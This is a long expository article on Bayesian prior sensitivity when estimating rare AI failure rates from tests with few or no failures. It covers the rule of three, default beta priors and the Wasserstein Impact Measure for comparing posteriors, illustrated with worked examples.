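# Prior sensitivity in Bayesian estimates of rare AI failure rates: what distances between posteriors reveal

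## What do a few hundred trials with no failures say about a failure rate?

A failure rate is the probability that one trial of a system, on an input from a stated distribution, shows behaviour that assessors consider dangerous. For an AI model, a trial may be one prompt and the model's reply, and a failure may be usable instructions for a weapon or an attempt to disable monitoring software. Assessors can't observe the rate directly, so they run trials, count the failures and infer the rate from the count.

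A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that expresses what the assessor believes before the test. Combining the prior with the test data gives the posterior, the distribution that expresses what the assessor believes afterwards. Prior sensitivity is how much the posterior, and any conclusion drawn from it, depends on the prior. It usually decreases as data accumulate, but it decreases slowly for rare events because even a long test may contain few of them or none. Tests of AI models for dangerous behaviour often produce few failures or none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight public test suites, which ranged from 250 to 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, has 520.

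Suppose an assessor runs 200 trials of a model, sees no failures, and wants to report that the failure rate is below 1%. This is a threshold claim, meaning a claim that the rate is below a fixed value. The assessor will accept it if its posterior probability is at least 95%. The verdict is whether the claim passes, and here it depends on which of two standard priors the assessor picks.

### From trials to a posterior

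Write p for the failure rate, n for the number of trials and k for the number of failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

P(k failures given p) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. After the test, k and n are known and only p is unknown. The expression, as a function of p, is the likelihood. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − p)^n.

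Observing no failures in 200 trials nearly rules out a true failure rate of 5%, because a model with that rate would produce such a result only about once in 28,500 tests of that length. The chance of seeing no failures is 13.4% at a true rate of 1%, 37% at 0.5%, 82% at 0.1%, and 98% at 0.01%. The result is therefore modest evidence against a rate of 1% and barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, so the prior largely determines how belief is divided among these very low rates.

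The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the test inputs represent those in deployment. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 independent trials. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each in light of the last, has run only one trial. A clean result bounds the failure rate on the distribution that supplied the test prompts, but bounds the rate in deployment only if something links the two distributions. The calculations below make both assumptions, so only the prior is in dispute.

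Most assessors who use a prior for a failure rate p choose a beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), with a and b positive, and its mean is a/(a + b). It is convenient because its density has the same form as the likelihood. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior and k failures in n trials give a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the prior as equivalent to having seen a failures in a + b earlier trials.

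When k is zero, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The 200 trials are added to the second parameter, and a keeps the value the assessor chose. Because a governs the shape of the distribution near zero, it is the part of the prior that matters most for a rare failure, yet a test with no failures never changes it. The posterior mean, a/(a + b + n), is very nearly proportional to a.

In *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017) proved that for a broad class of priors that includes the beta family, the posterior mean is close to the true rate with high probability once the expected number of events (n times p) exceeds a constant that depends on the prior. They also showed that no weaker condition on the sample size is enough. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the expected number of failures in 200 trials is one.

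### The observed rate of zero and the rule of three

The observed failure rate, k/n, is a poor estimate when it is zero, because a model that fails once in 200 uses on average still has better than a one-in-three chance of getting through 200 trials without a failure. This can happen even in long tests. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) puts the chance of observing no failures in 1,000 trials at about 0.7% when the true rate is 0.5%.

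The usual error bar does not help because it uses the standard error, the square root of (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n, which is also zero when k = 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval then collapses to a single point, wrongly suggesting certainty.

Medical statisticians use the term "zero-numerator problem" for the task of estimating the probability of an event that could happen but has not yet appeared in the data. The standard remedy is the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials without the event. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces the first discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its continued use in regulatory practice. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known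 in 1983 with their article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The 95% upper limit is the highest failure rate p at which n trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n for large n. With 200 trials, 3/n gives 1.5% and the exact solution is 1.49%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend the exact form partly because it works at any confidence level. At 99%, the limit for 200 clean trials rises to 2.3%.

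Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to check whether surgeons were too optimistic about keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. They collected published series of these operations, none of which reported a vascular injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They considered it premature, and possibly irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

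The exact solution is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k failures, that bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. Kaur recommends that AI developers publish this bound alongside any result with no failures, and calculates 0.57% for a run of AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure. Software often returns a two-sided interval by default, which has a higher upper limit. For 0 failures in 200 trials, the two-sided 95% interval extends to 1.83%.

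Much of the appeal of a Clopper-Pearson bound is that it needs no prior. But its 95% confidence level means that, across many tests, bounds computed this way lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not give the probability that this model's failure rate is below 1%, which is what the assessor in the example wants to state. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the method too conservative in practice, with wider intervals than necessary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound is trivially zero when the sample contains no harmful output.

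### Three default priors

To attach a probability to the claim itself, the assessor needs a prior. Many assessors want one that reflects no opinion, and statisticians have proposed several. Three are common for a rate between 0 and 1. All three are beta distributions or limiting cases of them, and they differ mainly in how much weight they put near zero.

**The uniform prior, Beta(1,1),** is the oldest of the three and treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. According to the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Thomas Bayes argued for it in a paper published in 1763 as the right choice for someone "completely ignorant", and Laplace used it in 1774. Bayes seems to have doubted the argument, which may be one reason the paper did not appear in his lifetime.

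Modern defenders of the uniform prior have a more practical case. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that among the common default priors only the uniform and one named after Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. The uniform prior agrees because the posterior after n trials with no failures is Beta(1, n + 1), whose 95% point, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), is the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with one more trial. An assessor who uses the uniform prior will therefore seldom disagree with a colleague who avoids priors. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, defended it again, against newer "objective" priors that he found inadequate when some counts are zero.

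The main objection to a flat prior is that someone who knows nothing about a rate should also know nothing about any rescaling of it, but a prior that is flat over the rate p is not flat over, for example, the square root of p. Two people could both claim to have no opinion about the rate and still disagree. If one spreads belief evenly over p and the other spreads it evenly over the square root of p, the first gives failure rates below 1% a probability of 1%, and the second gives them a probability of 10%.

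**The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2,1/2),** avoids this objection. Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would lead to the same beliefs whatever scale an assessor used. His rule sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish between neighbouring values of a parameter. For a single trial the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which rises without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

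Jeffreys was less committed to this prior than later users have been. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) found that he first suggests it in his book with little justification and remarks that one might as well use the uniform. He later derives it from the invariance rule and calls the alternatives unsatisfactory. A further worry for rare events is that the prior already favours rates near zero, and a test with no failures favours them too, so the two reinforce each other.

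**The Haldane prior, Beta(0,0),** has a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). The *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains each of the three default priors by the scale on which it is flat, which for Haldane's is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For small rates, the prior therefore gives every tenfold range equal weight, so a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% is as plausible as one between 0.1% and 1%. It adds no imaginary trials, so the posterior mean is k/n. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, report that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the prior in 1932 for the rates of rare events, eight months after Jeffreys had derived it.

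This prior has infinite total weight, and the posterior is a probability distribution only after at least one failure and one success. With no failures, the posterior still has infinite weight near zero, so the prior can't be used here. Haldane handled a count of zero differently, by placing a lump of prior probability on a rate of exactly zero and spreading the rest over positive rates. If the lump is w and the rest is uniform, the probability that the rate is exactly zero after n trials with no failures is (n + 1)w/(nw + 1).

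Winkler and colleagues tested how much the choice of default prior matters, using a medical example in which 167 patients had received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had reacted badly. As they varied the prior from Beta(1,1) towards Beta(0,0), the 95% upper bound on the risk fell from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero. They concluded that when accepted defaults disagree this much, nobody can call the analysis objective. They also objected that all the symmetric defaults put half of the prior probability on rates above 50%. Hardly anyone believes such high rates are that likely for a contrast agent, and few would believe it of dangerous behaviour by a commercial AI model.

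### Two verdicts from the same 200 trials

The Haldane prior gives no usable posterior here, so only the other two priors can be compared. The failure rate has a 95% posterior probability of being below the upper credible bound in the table.

| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the rate is below 1% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Posterior after 0 failures in 200 trials | Beta(1, 201) | Beta(1/2, 200.5) |
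| Posterior probability that the rate is below 1% | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| 95% upper credible bound | 1.48% | 0.95% |
| Verdict on "below 1%" at the 95% standard | not accepted | accepted |

Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability of a rate below 1% is 1 − 0.99^201, which is easy to check by hand. The Jeffreys figure comes from the beta distribution function in any statistics package. The test moved both assessors a long way. The one with the uniform prior went from odds of 99 to 1 against the claim to about 6.5 to 1 in its favour, and the one with the Jeffreys prior went from about 15 to 1 against to 21 to 1 in favour. A 95% standard requires odds of 19 to 1, so only the second assessor's odds meet it.

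In a case like this the conclusion rests on the prior, meaning that the verdict changes across the priors a reasonable assessor might hold. This is narrower than prior sensitivity in general, since changing the prior always moves the posterior somewhat. The same two posteriors give the claim "below 2%" probabilities of 98.3% and 99.6%, and both assessors accept it. They give "below 0.5%" probabilities of about 63% and 84%, and both decline to accept it. Only the verdict on the claim in between depends on the choice of prior, although the posteriors, and therefore any distance between them, are the same for all three claims.

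Without the word "reasonable" in this definition, every conclusion would rest on the prior, because a sufficiently stubborn prior can overturn any conclusion. The uniform and Jeffreys priors clearly qualify by convention, since textbooks recommend both and neither was designed to produce a particular answer. But other priors may also be reasonable, and even one that differs slightly from a default can change the conclusion. Suppose an assessor keeps the uniform prior but follows Haldane in reserving a 1% probability for the possibility that the model never fails in this way. After 200 clean trials, that possibility has a probability of 67%, and the probability that the failure rate is below 1% reaches 95.6%, which is enough to accept a claim that failed under the uniform prior alone.

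Background knowledge can change the result more than any choice between default priors. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues built a prior from the known risk of the older agent, 0.15%, and a judgment that the new one was 95% likely to carry a risk below 0.75%. After 167 clean cases, the upper bound was 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three value. Background knowledge can also raise the estimated risk. An assessor who has reason to expect trouble, and whose prior is equivalent to two failures in 100 earlier trials, would give the claim in the running example a probability of only 80%. Whether either kind of prior is reasonable depends on how closely the earlier system resembles the one under test, which the assessor cannot learn from the 200 trials.

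### Threshold claims and expected failures

People commonly want a failure rate so they can make a threshold claim or forecast how many failures to expect in use. These purposes require different summaries of the posterior, and one summary can depend on the prior when the other does not.

The posterior mean is the relevant summary for a forecast because it equals the probability that the next trial fails. It is 0.50% under the uniform prior and 0.25% under the Jeffreys prior. Over 100,000 uses with inputs like those in the test, the first assessor should expect about 495 failures and the second about 249. The first assessor would also put the chance of no failures in another 200 trials at 50%, while the second would put it at 71%.

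An upper bound is the wrong number to put into such a forecast. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe 3/n as a worst case and suggest 2/(5n) when a decision needs a single best estimate. For 200 trials that is 0.2%, somewhat below both posterior means. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders in which the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive, after some 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the posterior mean instead, from a prior based on expert advice, gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious bound had made the disorder seem about a third as likely.

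More trials without a failure can settle whether the failure rate is below a threshold, yet leave the ratio between forecasts from different priors almost unchanged. If the assessor had run 400 trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% would be 98.2% under the uniform prior and higher under the Jeffreys prior, so the verdict would no longer depend on which prior the assessor used. The expected number of failures in 100,000 uses would still be about twice as high under the uniform prior (249) as under the Jeffreys prior (125), and further trials without a failure would not reduce that ratio.

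## How does the Wasserstein distance between two posteriors measure the effect of the prior?

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. When the two distributions are posteriors from the same data but different priors, the distance measures how much the choice of prior mattered for those data.

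The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient ways to move material from one arrangement to another. Computer scientists call it the earth mover's distance. Its versions differ in how heavily they penalise long moves. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average length of the moves, while the Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the average squared length, so long moves count for more. Work on priors mostly uses Wasserstein-1.

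### Three definitions of the same distance

Suppose two assessors agree that a model's failure rate is 0%, 1% or 3%, and disagree only about how likely each value is.

| Failure rate | 0% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second assessor's probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

To turn the first assessor's distribution into the second's, we can move a probability of 0.1 from 0% to 1% and a probability of 0.2 from 0% to 3%, leaving the rest where it is. The average distance moved is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7 percentage points. No other plan for moving the probability has a smaller average, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.7 percentage points. In general, a plan is a joint distribution for two failure rates, X and Y, in which X follows the first distribution and Y follows the second. The distance is the smallest average of |X − Y| over all such plans.

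The Wasserstein-1 distance can also be calculated by comparing means. It is the largest difference between the two posteriors in the mean of any function of the failure rate whose slope stays between −1 and 1. The failure rate itself is one such function. Its mean is 0.6% for the first assessor and 1.3% for the second, and the difference of 0.7 percentage points already equals the distance.

The difference in means can also be smaller than the distance. If one assessor is certain that the rate is 1% and another splits belief evenly between 0% and 2%, both expect a rate of 1%. To match the first assessor's distribution, half of the second's probability has to move up by one percentage point and half has to move down by the same amount, so the distance is one percentage point. The function that attains this distance is the absolute difference between the failure rate and 1%, whose mean is zero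 for the first assessor and one percentage point for the second.

This second definition gives a limit on how much two assessors' forecasts can differ. Forecasts depend on the posterior mean, so if two posteriors are 0.7 percentage points apart, their forecasts for 100,000 uses can differ by at most 700 failures. The same limit does not apply to the probability that the rate is below a threshold, because that probability is the mean of a function that jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold and so has no limit on its slope.

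**The area between two curves.** The cumulative distribution function, F(t), gives the probability that the failure rate is at most t. In 1974, S. S. Vallender published a formula for the Wasserstein-1 distance between distributions on a line:

W = ∫ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)| dt

In the example, the two functions are 0.6 and 0.3 for t between 0% and 1%, and 0.9 and 0.7 for t between 1% and 3%. The area between them is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, which is again 0.7 percentage points.

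At each value of t, the vertical gap between the curves is the difference between the probabilities the two assessors assign to the rate being at most t. The Wasserstein distance adds up these gaps over all values of t, which gives the area between the curves. Adding up the horizontal gaps gives the same area. The horizontal gap at each probability level is the difference between the assessors' upper credible bounds, so the distance is also the average of these differences over all levels from 0% to 100%. At a particular level, such as 95%, the difference may be much larger than this average.

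### From one flat prior to any pair of priors

In theory, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but this result holds in the limit, so an assessor can't use it to find how much the prior matters after 200 trials. Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015), in *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact*, proposed measuring this with the Wasserstein-1 distance between the posterior from a chosen prior and the posterior from a flat prior. For a failure rate, the flat prior is the uniform prior, and the posterior it gives has the same shape as the likelihood.

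Their calculations supported the familiar view that reasonable priors have minor effects in large samples, but only "if the data are benign". The condition matters in their example of normally distributed measurements with a normal prior, where the distance depends on the gap between the average of the measurements and the mean of the prior. A prior centred far from the data therefore has much more influence than one centred near it, even with the same number of measurements.

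Comparing each prior with a flat one is a limitation when neither of the priors under discussion is flat. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (Ghaderinezhad and Ley, 2018) extends the method to any two priors, provided that the range of values possible under one posterior lies inside the range possible under the other. Two beta priors always meet this condition, since every failure rate between 0 and 1 is possible under both.

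Both papers relied on bounds because the exact distance is often hard to derive by hand. *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)* (Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien, 2020) instead proposed computing the distance numerically for whatever priors and data an analyst has. The WIM keeps the earlier papers' definition but drops their restriction on ranges, and requires only that both posteriors have finite means. Posteriors for a failure rate always meet this requirement because the rate can't exceed 1.

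*Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance between one person's prior and posterior to measure how much a study changed that person's beliefs. *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) proves a bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance between two posteriors in terms of the Wasserstein-2 distance between their priors. Unlike these two approaches, the WIM compares only the two posteriors.

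### The central theorem

The bounds remain useful even for an analyst who can compute the distance directly, because they show what makes it large or small. Let r(p) be the second prior's density divided by the first's at failure rate p, and let r′(p) be the slope of this ratio. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two posterior means, and let E₁ stand for an average over the first posterior. Under mild conditions, Ghaderinezhad and Ley showed that

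|m₁ − m₂| ≤ W ≤ E₁[τ(p) × |r′(p)|] / E₁[r(p)]

The lower bound follows from the second definition of the distance. The failure rate itself is a permitted function because it has slope 1, so the largest difference in means over all permitted functions is at least the difference between the posterior means.

The upper bound contains a function τ(p), the Stein kernel of the first posterior. If f is the density of that posterior, the kernel is

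τ(p) = (1/f(p)) × ∫₀^p (m₁ − y) f(y) dy

The kernel at a failure rate p is the integral of (m − x)f(x) over all rates x below p, divided by f(p), where f is the posterior density and m is its mean. The kernel is never negative, falls to zero at the ends of the range, and has an average over the posterior equal to the posterior variance. It can be thought of as a variance that depends on p. For a normal distribution, it is constant and equals the ordinary variance. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, it is p(1 − p)/(a + b), which is small near 0 and 1.

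The kernel is named after Charles Stein, who in 1972 introduced a method for proving that one distribution is close to another. Ley and colleagues adapted the method to pairs of distributions in which one is a reweighted version of the other. Two posteriors from the same data are such a pair, because multiplying the first by r(p) and rescaling gives the second.

The argument has three steps. Reweighting shifts the mean from m₁ to m₂, and the size of the shift depends on how strongly the ratio r(p) rises or falls with p. Integration by parts then expresses the shift exactly:

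m₂ − m₁ = E₁[τ(p) × r′(p)] / E₁[r(p)]

Finally, Ley and colleagues prove that if any other permitted function replaces the failure rate in this calculation, the quantity that replaces τ(p) is no larger than τ(p) in absolute value. So no permitted function can produce a difference greater than the upper bound.

The lower and upper bounds differ only in how they combine regions where the ratio of the priors rises with regions where it falls. The contributions of these regions can cancel in the lower bound, but the upper bound adds them together. If the ratio only rises or only falls, nothing cancels, so the bounds are equal and the distance is exactly the difference between the posterior means.

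For two beta priors, this condition is easy to check. The ratio of a Beta(a₂, b₂) density to a Beta(a₁, b₁) density is proportional to p^(a₂ − a₁) × (1 − p)^(b₂ − b₁). It rises or falls throughout if the two exponents have opposite signs or if exactly one of them is zero. For example, the ratio of Beta(1, 10), which favours low failure rates, to the uniform prior falls throughout because the first exponent is zero and the second is positive. After a test with 10 failures in 200 trials, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 5.45% and Beta(1, 10) gives 5.21%. The distance is exactly the difference between the means, 0.23 percentage points.

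Ley and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound for comparisons with a flat prior. It is the variance of the flat-prior posterior multiplied by the steepest slope of the rescaled ratio, so it doesn't require the kernel. But many common priors for failure rates, including the Jeffreys prior, become infinitely steep near 0, which makes the bound infinite.

### The Jeffreys prior against the uniform prior

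The ratio of the Jeffreys prior to the uniform prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which falls until p reaches 50% and then rises, so the bounds don't coincide exactly.

After k failures in n trials, the posterior from the uniform prior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with Stein kernel p(1 − p)/(n + 2). The upper bound can also be written as an average over the Jeffreys posterior, with the slope of the logarithm of r(p) in place of r′(p). That slope is (2p − 1)/(2p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Multiplying by the kernel cancels the troublesome factor p(1 − p), leaving

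W ≤ average of |2p − 1| / (2(n + 2))

Since |2p − 1| is at most 1, the distance is at most 1/(2(n + 2)), whatever the data. With 200 trials, the limit is just under 0.25 percentage points. The Jeffreys prior's infinite peak at zero has a limited effect on this distance because the kernel shrinks to zero there.

Ley and colleagues replace the average with a quantity that is easier to calculate. With s for the standard deviation of the Jeffreys posterior, their two bounds simplify to

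|n/2 − k| / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) ≤ W ≤ |n/2 − k| / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) + s/(n + 2)

The lower bound is the difference between the posterior means. It is zero when exactly half of the trials fail, because both priors are symmetric around 50% and so both posteriors are centred there. It grows as the number of failures moves away from half in either direction, because the uniform prior's extra weight in the middle pulls its posterior back towards 50% more strongly.

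Doubling the number of trials, n, roughly halves the distance if the share of failures stays the same and is not close to half. If the share is close to half, the distance shrinks faster, at least in proportion to 1/n^(3/2).

The preprint on the WIM lists comparable formulas for the Haldane prior and for Beta(1/3,1/3), another proposed default. The table applies them to a test with 10 failures in 200 trials, where the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 5.45%.

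| Prior compared with the uniform | Posterior mean | Lower bound on distance | Upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 5.22% | 0.222 points | 0.229 points |
| Beta(1/3,1/3) | 5.15% | 0.296 points | 0.330 points |
| Haldane, Beta(0,0) | 5.00% | 0.446 points | 0.461 points |

The distance from the uniform posterior grows as the prior's parameters approach zero. A figure caption in the preprint describes Beta(1/3,1/3) as very close to the uniform prior, but the preprint's own formula contradicts this, placing the posterior from Beta(1/3,1/3) about a third further from the uniform posterior than the Jeffreys posterior is.

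The bounds are sometimes much further apart. *On the Impact of the Choice of the Prior in Bayesian Statistics* (Ghaderinezhad and Ley, 2019) compares the uniform prior with many other beta priors, using simulated data with a true rate of 20%. For Beta(2, 5), whose mean of 29% is fairly near the true rate, the lower bound averaged 0.08 percentage points and the upper bound 0.80, a tenfold difference. For Beta(1000, 2), which expresses near-certainty that almost every trial produces the event, both bounds were about 55 points. A strong prior that conflicts with the data can thus produce a very large distance, and in that case the bounds give a close estimate of it.

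### Computing the WIM

For a single failure rate with beta priors, an analyst can compute the WIM directly from Vallender's formula. Any statistics package can compute the two cumulative distribution functions, and numerical integration gives the area between them. More complicated models often lack a usable formula for these functions. For those models, Ghaderinezhad and colleagues recommend drawing random samples from each posterior and computing the distance between the samples, for which they use the R package transport.

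They tested this procedure on counts that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of events in a fixed period, with gamma priors for the average count. For some pairs of gamma priors, the ratio of the priors only rises or only falls as the average count increases, so the theorem gives the exact distance. With 10 observations per dataset, 1,000 datasets per setting and 10,000 draws from each posterior, the median difference between the computed and exact values was 0.00078, which they report as 0.08% of the true distance. The theorem's formula was also very accurate for pairs of priors that did not satisfy its condition.

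They then ran a simulation comparing the Jeffreys, Haldane and Beta(1/3,1/3) priors with the uniform prior on binomial data, the kind a safety test produces. The true rates ran from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, and the tests had 10, 50, 100 or 200 trials. For each combination they generated 1,000 datasets, computed the bounds, and estimated the WIM from 10,000 draws per posterior.

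The WIM was very close to the lower bound for every prior, number of trials and true rate, and they concluded that the upper bound is probably too pessimistic. The theorem explains why the WIM is so close to the lower bound when the true rate is well away from 50%. The ratio of the Jeffreys prior to the uniform prior falls until 50% and then rises, but a posterior centred near 5% after 200 trials has almost no probability above 50%. Switching between the priors therefore shifts probability almost entirely in one direction, so the distance is almost exactly the difference in means.

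Ghaderinezhad and colleagues also report that accuracy was highest for rates near 50% and decreased towards 0% and 100%. The width of the bounds can't explain this, because the bounds are furthest apart when about half of the trials fail and get closer together towards either extreme. The pattern is a reason for caution about rare failures, because the simulation didn't test rates below 5%. A model with a 5% failure rate would fail about ten times in 200 trials. In the shortest tests, which had 10 trials, about 60% of the datasets at that rate would contain no failures, but averaging over 1,000 datasets hides how the measure behaves in those cases.

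Random sampling also adds error. After 10 failures in 200 trials, two separate samples of 10,000 draws from the same posterior would typically be about 0.03 percentage points apart, although the true distance is zero. That error is small but noticeable compared with the distance of 0.22 points between the Jeffreys and uniform posteriors for these data. Averaging over many datasets reduces random variation in a simulation, but an assessor has only one dataset. Numerical integration avoids the problem for beta posteriors.

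The simulation that compares the WIM with the bounds appears only in the preprint. The journal version, by Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien (2021), keeps the binomial simulations but uses them to compare the WIM with two other measures of prior influence.

### Two worked datasets

The journal version applies the WIM to two real analyses in which the choice of prior matters. One uses the frontier dataset, a sample of 50 values from a skewed version of the normal distribution. The true value of the skew parameter is 5, but the likelihood keeps rising as the parameter grows, so the usual best-fitting estimate is infinite. As in a test with no failures, the best-fitting value lies at the edge of the permitted range, and the posterior depends more on the prior.

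Ghaderinezhad and colleagues compared six priors for the skew parameter. The posteriors from a flat prior and a prior based on the Bayes-Laplace rule were furthest apart, at a distance of 3.14. Those from a normal prior and a skewed normal prior were closest, at 0.04, which suggests that an analyst choosing between these two can use the simpler normal prior.

Unexpectedly, a prior designed to be uninformative had a slightly larger effect, measured from the flat prior (2.21), than the two informative priors did (2.08 and 2.07). To see how much such numbers depend on the particular sample, the researchers used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new datasets from the original one and recalculates the distances. The distances between the flat prior and the two informative priors varied the most, clearly more than the distance between the flat prior and the supposedly uninformative one. The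 researchers considered this pattern consistent with the priors' labels. The bootstrap can't help when a test has no failures, because every new dataset drawn from it also has none.

The other dataset comes from a bioassay, an experiment that measures the effect of a substance on living things. Researchers gave each of four doses to a separate group of five animals and recorded the deaths. The statistical model has an intercept and a slope, which together determine how the probability of death rises with the dose. Toxicologists usually care about the LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals, and it depends on both the intercept and the slope.

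Ghaderinezhad and colleagues compared a flat prior on the intercept and slope with a weakly informative prior that uses Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped with very heavy tails. They tried three widths for the slope's prior and left the intercept's prior unchanged. The table gives the WIM between each resulting posterior and the one from the flat prior.

| Width of the slope's prior | Both parameters together | Intercept | Slope | LD50 |
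|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.115 | 0.129 | 6.113 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 5.162 | 0.090 | 5.161 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 3.851 | 0.060 | 3.850 | 0.013 |

As expected, all of the distances shrink as the prior widens, because a wider prior behaves more like a flat one. The distance for both parameters together is almost the same as the distance for the slope alone, because the slope has larger numerical values and dominates the total. The intercept responded more strongly in relative terms, with its distance falling by 53% between the narrowest and widest priors, compared with 37% for the slope.

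For this reason, Ghaderinezhad and colleagues advise analysts to examine the marginal posteriors, meaning the separate posterior of each parameter. The same reasoning supports computing the WIM for the quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. The combined figure of 6.115 does not show how much the prior affected the LD50.

Working with one quantity at a time also avoids a problem with the formula for several parameters. Ghaderinezhad and colleagues extend Vallender's formula by integrating the difference between the joint cumulative distribution functions, but the result is generally not the Wasserstein distance when there is more than one parameter. Suppose two parameters both lie between 0 and 1, and one distribution puts all its probability at the point (0, 1) while another puts all of it at (1, 1). The Wasserstein distance is 1, because all the probability has to move a distance of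 1. The extended formula gives zero, because the joint functions differ only along an edge of the square, which has no area. Methods that solve the transport problem directly, such as those in the transport package, do not use this formula. *Bayesian prior impact assessment for dynamical systems described by ordinary differential equations*, by Mingo, Hale and Ley, has since extended the use of the WIM to models of changing systems, such as predator and prey populations.

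### Why this distance, and what counts as large

The Wasserstein distance is one of many ways to measure the difference between two distributions, and the reasons for choosing it are partly historical. Ghaderinezhad and Ley write in their 2019 chapter that they preferred it to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a widely used measure from information theory, because of its link with Stein's method, which let them prove bounds on the distance. That is a good mathematical reason, but it has little bearing on whether the distance suits a particular decision.

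The journal version gives reasons that matter more to users. The Wasserstein distance can be computed, and it has an intuitive meaning as the work needed to turn one distribution into another. It also accounts for how far apart values are, unlike the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If one assessor is certain that the failure rate is 1% and another is certain that it is 1.1%, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the second assessor were certain that the rate was 90%. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 89 points in the second, which better reflects how much the assessors disagree.

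The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart values are, so it has the same units as the parameter. A WIM of 0.0022 for a failure rate means 0.22 percentage points. If the rate were expressed as failures per thousand uses, the same distance would be 2.2. Using the logarithm of the rate would also change the relative size of differences. A move from 0.01% to 0.1% would count as much as a move from 1% to 10%, even though the first is 0.09 percentage points and the second is nine. Ghaderinezhad and colleagues acknowledge that the WIM is not comparable when a parameter is expressed in different ways. They name the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions, as a good alternative that does not change with the scale.

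The WIM also has no standard for what counts as large. Its developers describe it as a relative measure for comparing two priors, and suggest using the simpler prior if the distance between the resulting posteriors is small. They give no figure for "small", and no single figure could suit every parameter. Mingo Ndiwago and Hale have proposed a scaled version meant to make the size of the distance easier to interpret.

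Without such a standard, an analyst has to compare the distance with something else. After 10 failures in 200 trials, the distance between the Jeffreys and uniform posteriors is 0.22 percentage points. Most people would call that small, because it is about 4% of the estimated failure rate and one-seventh of the posterior standard deviation. In the running example, with no failures in 200 trials, the distance is only slightly larger, about 0.25 points, but it is half the failure rate an assessor with the uniform prior would expect.

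## Does the distance reveal a prior-dependent conclusion when no failures are seen?

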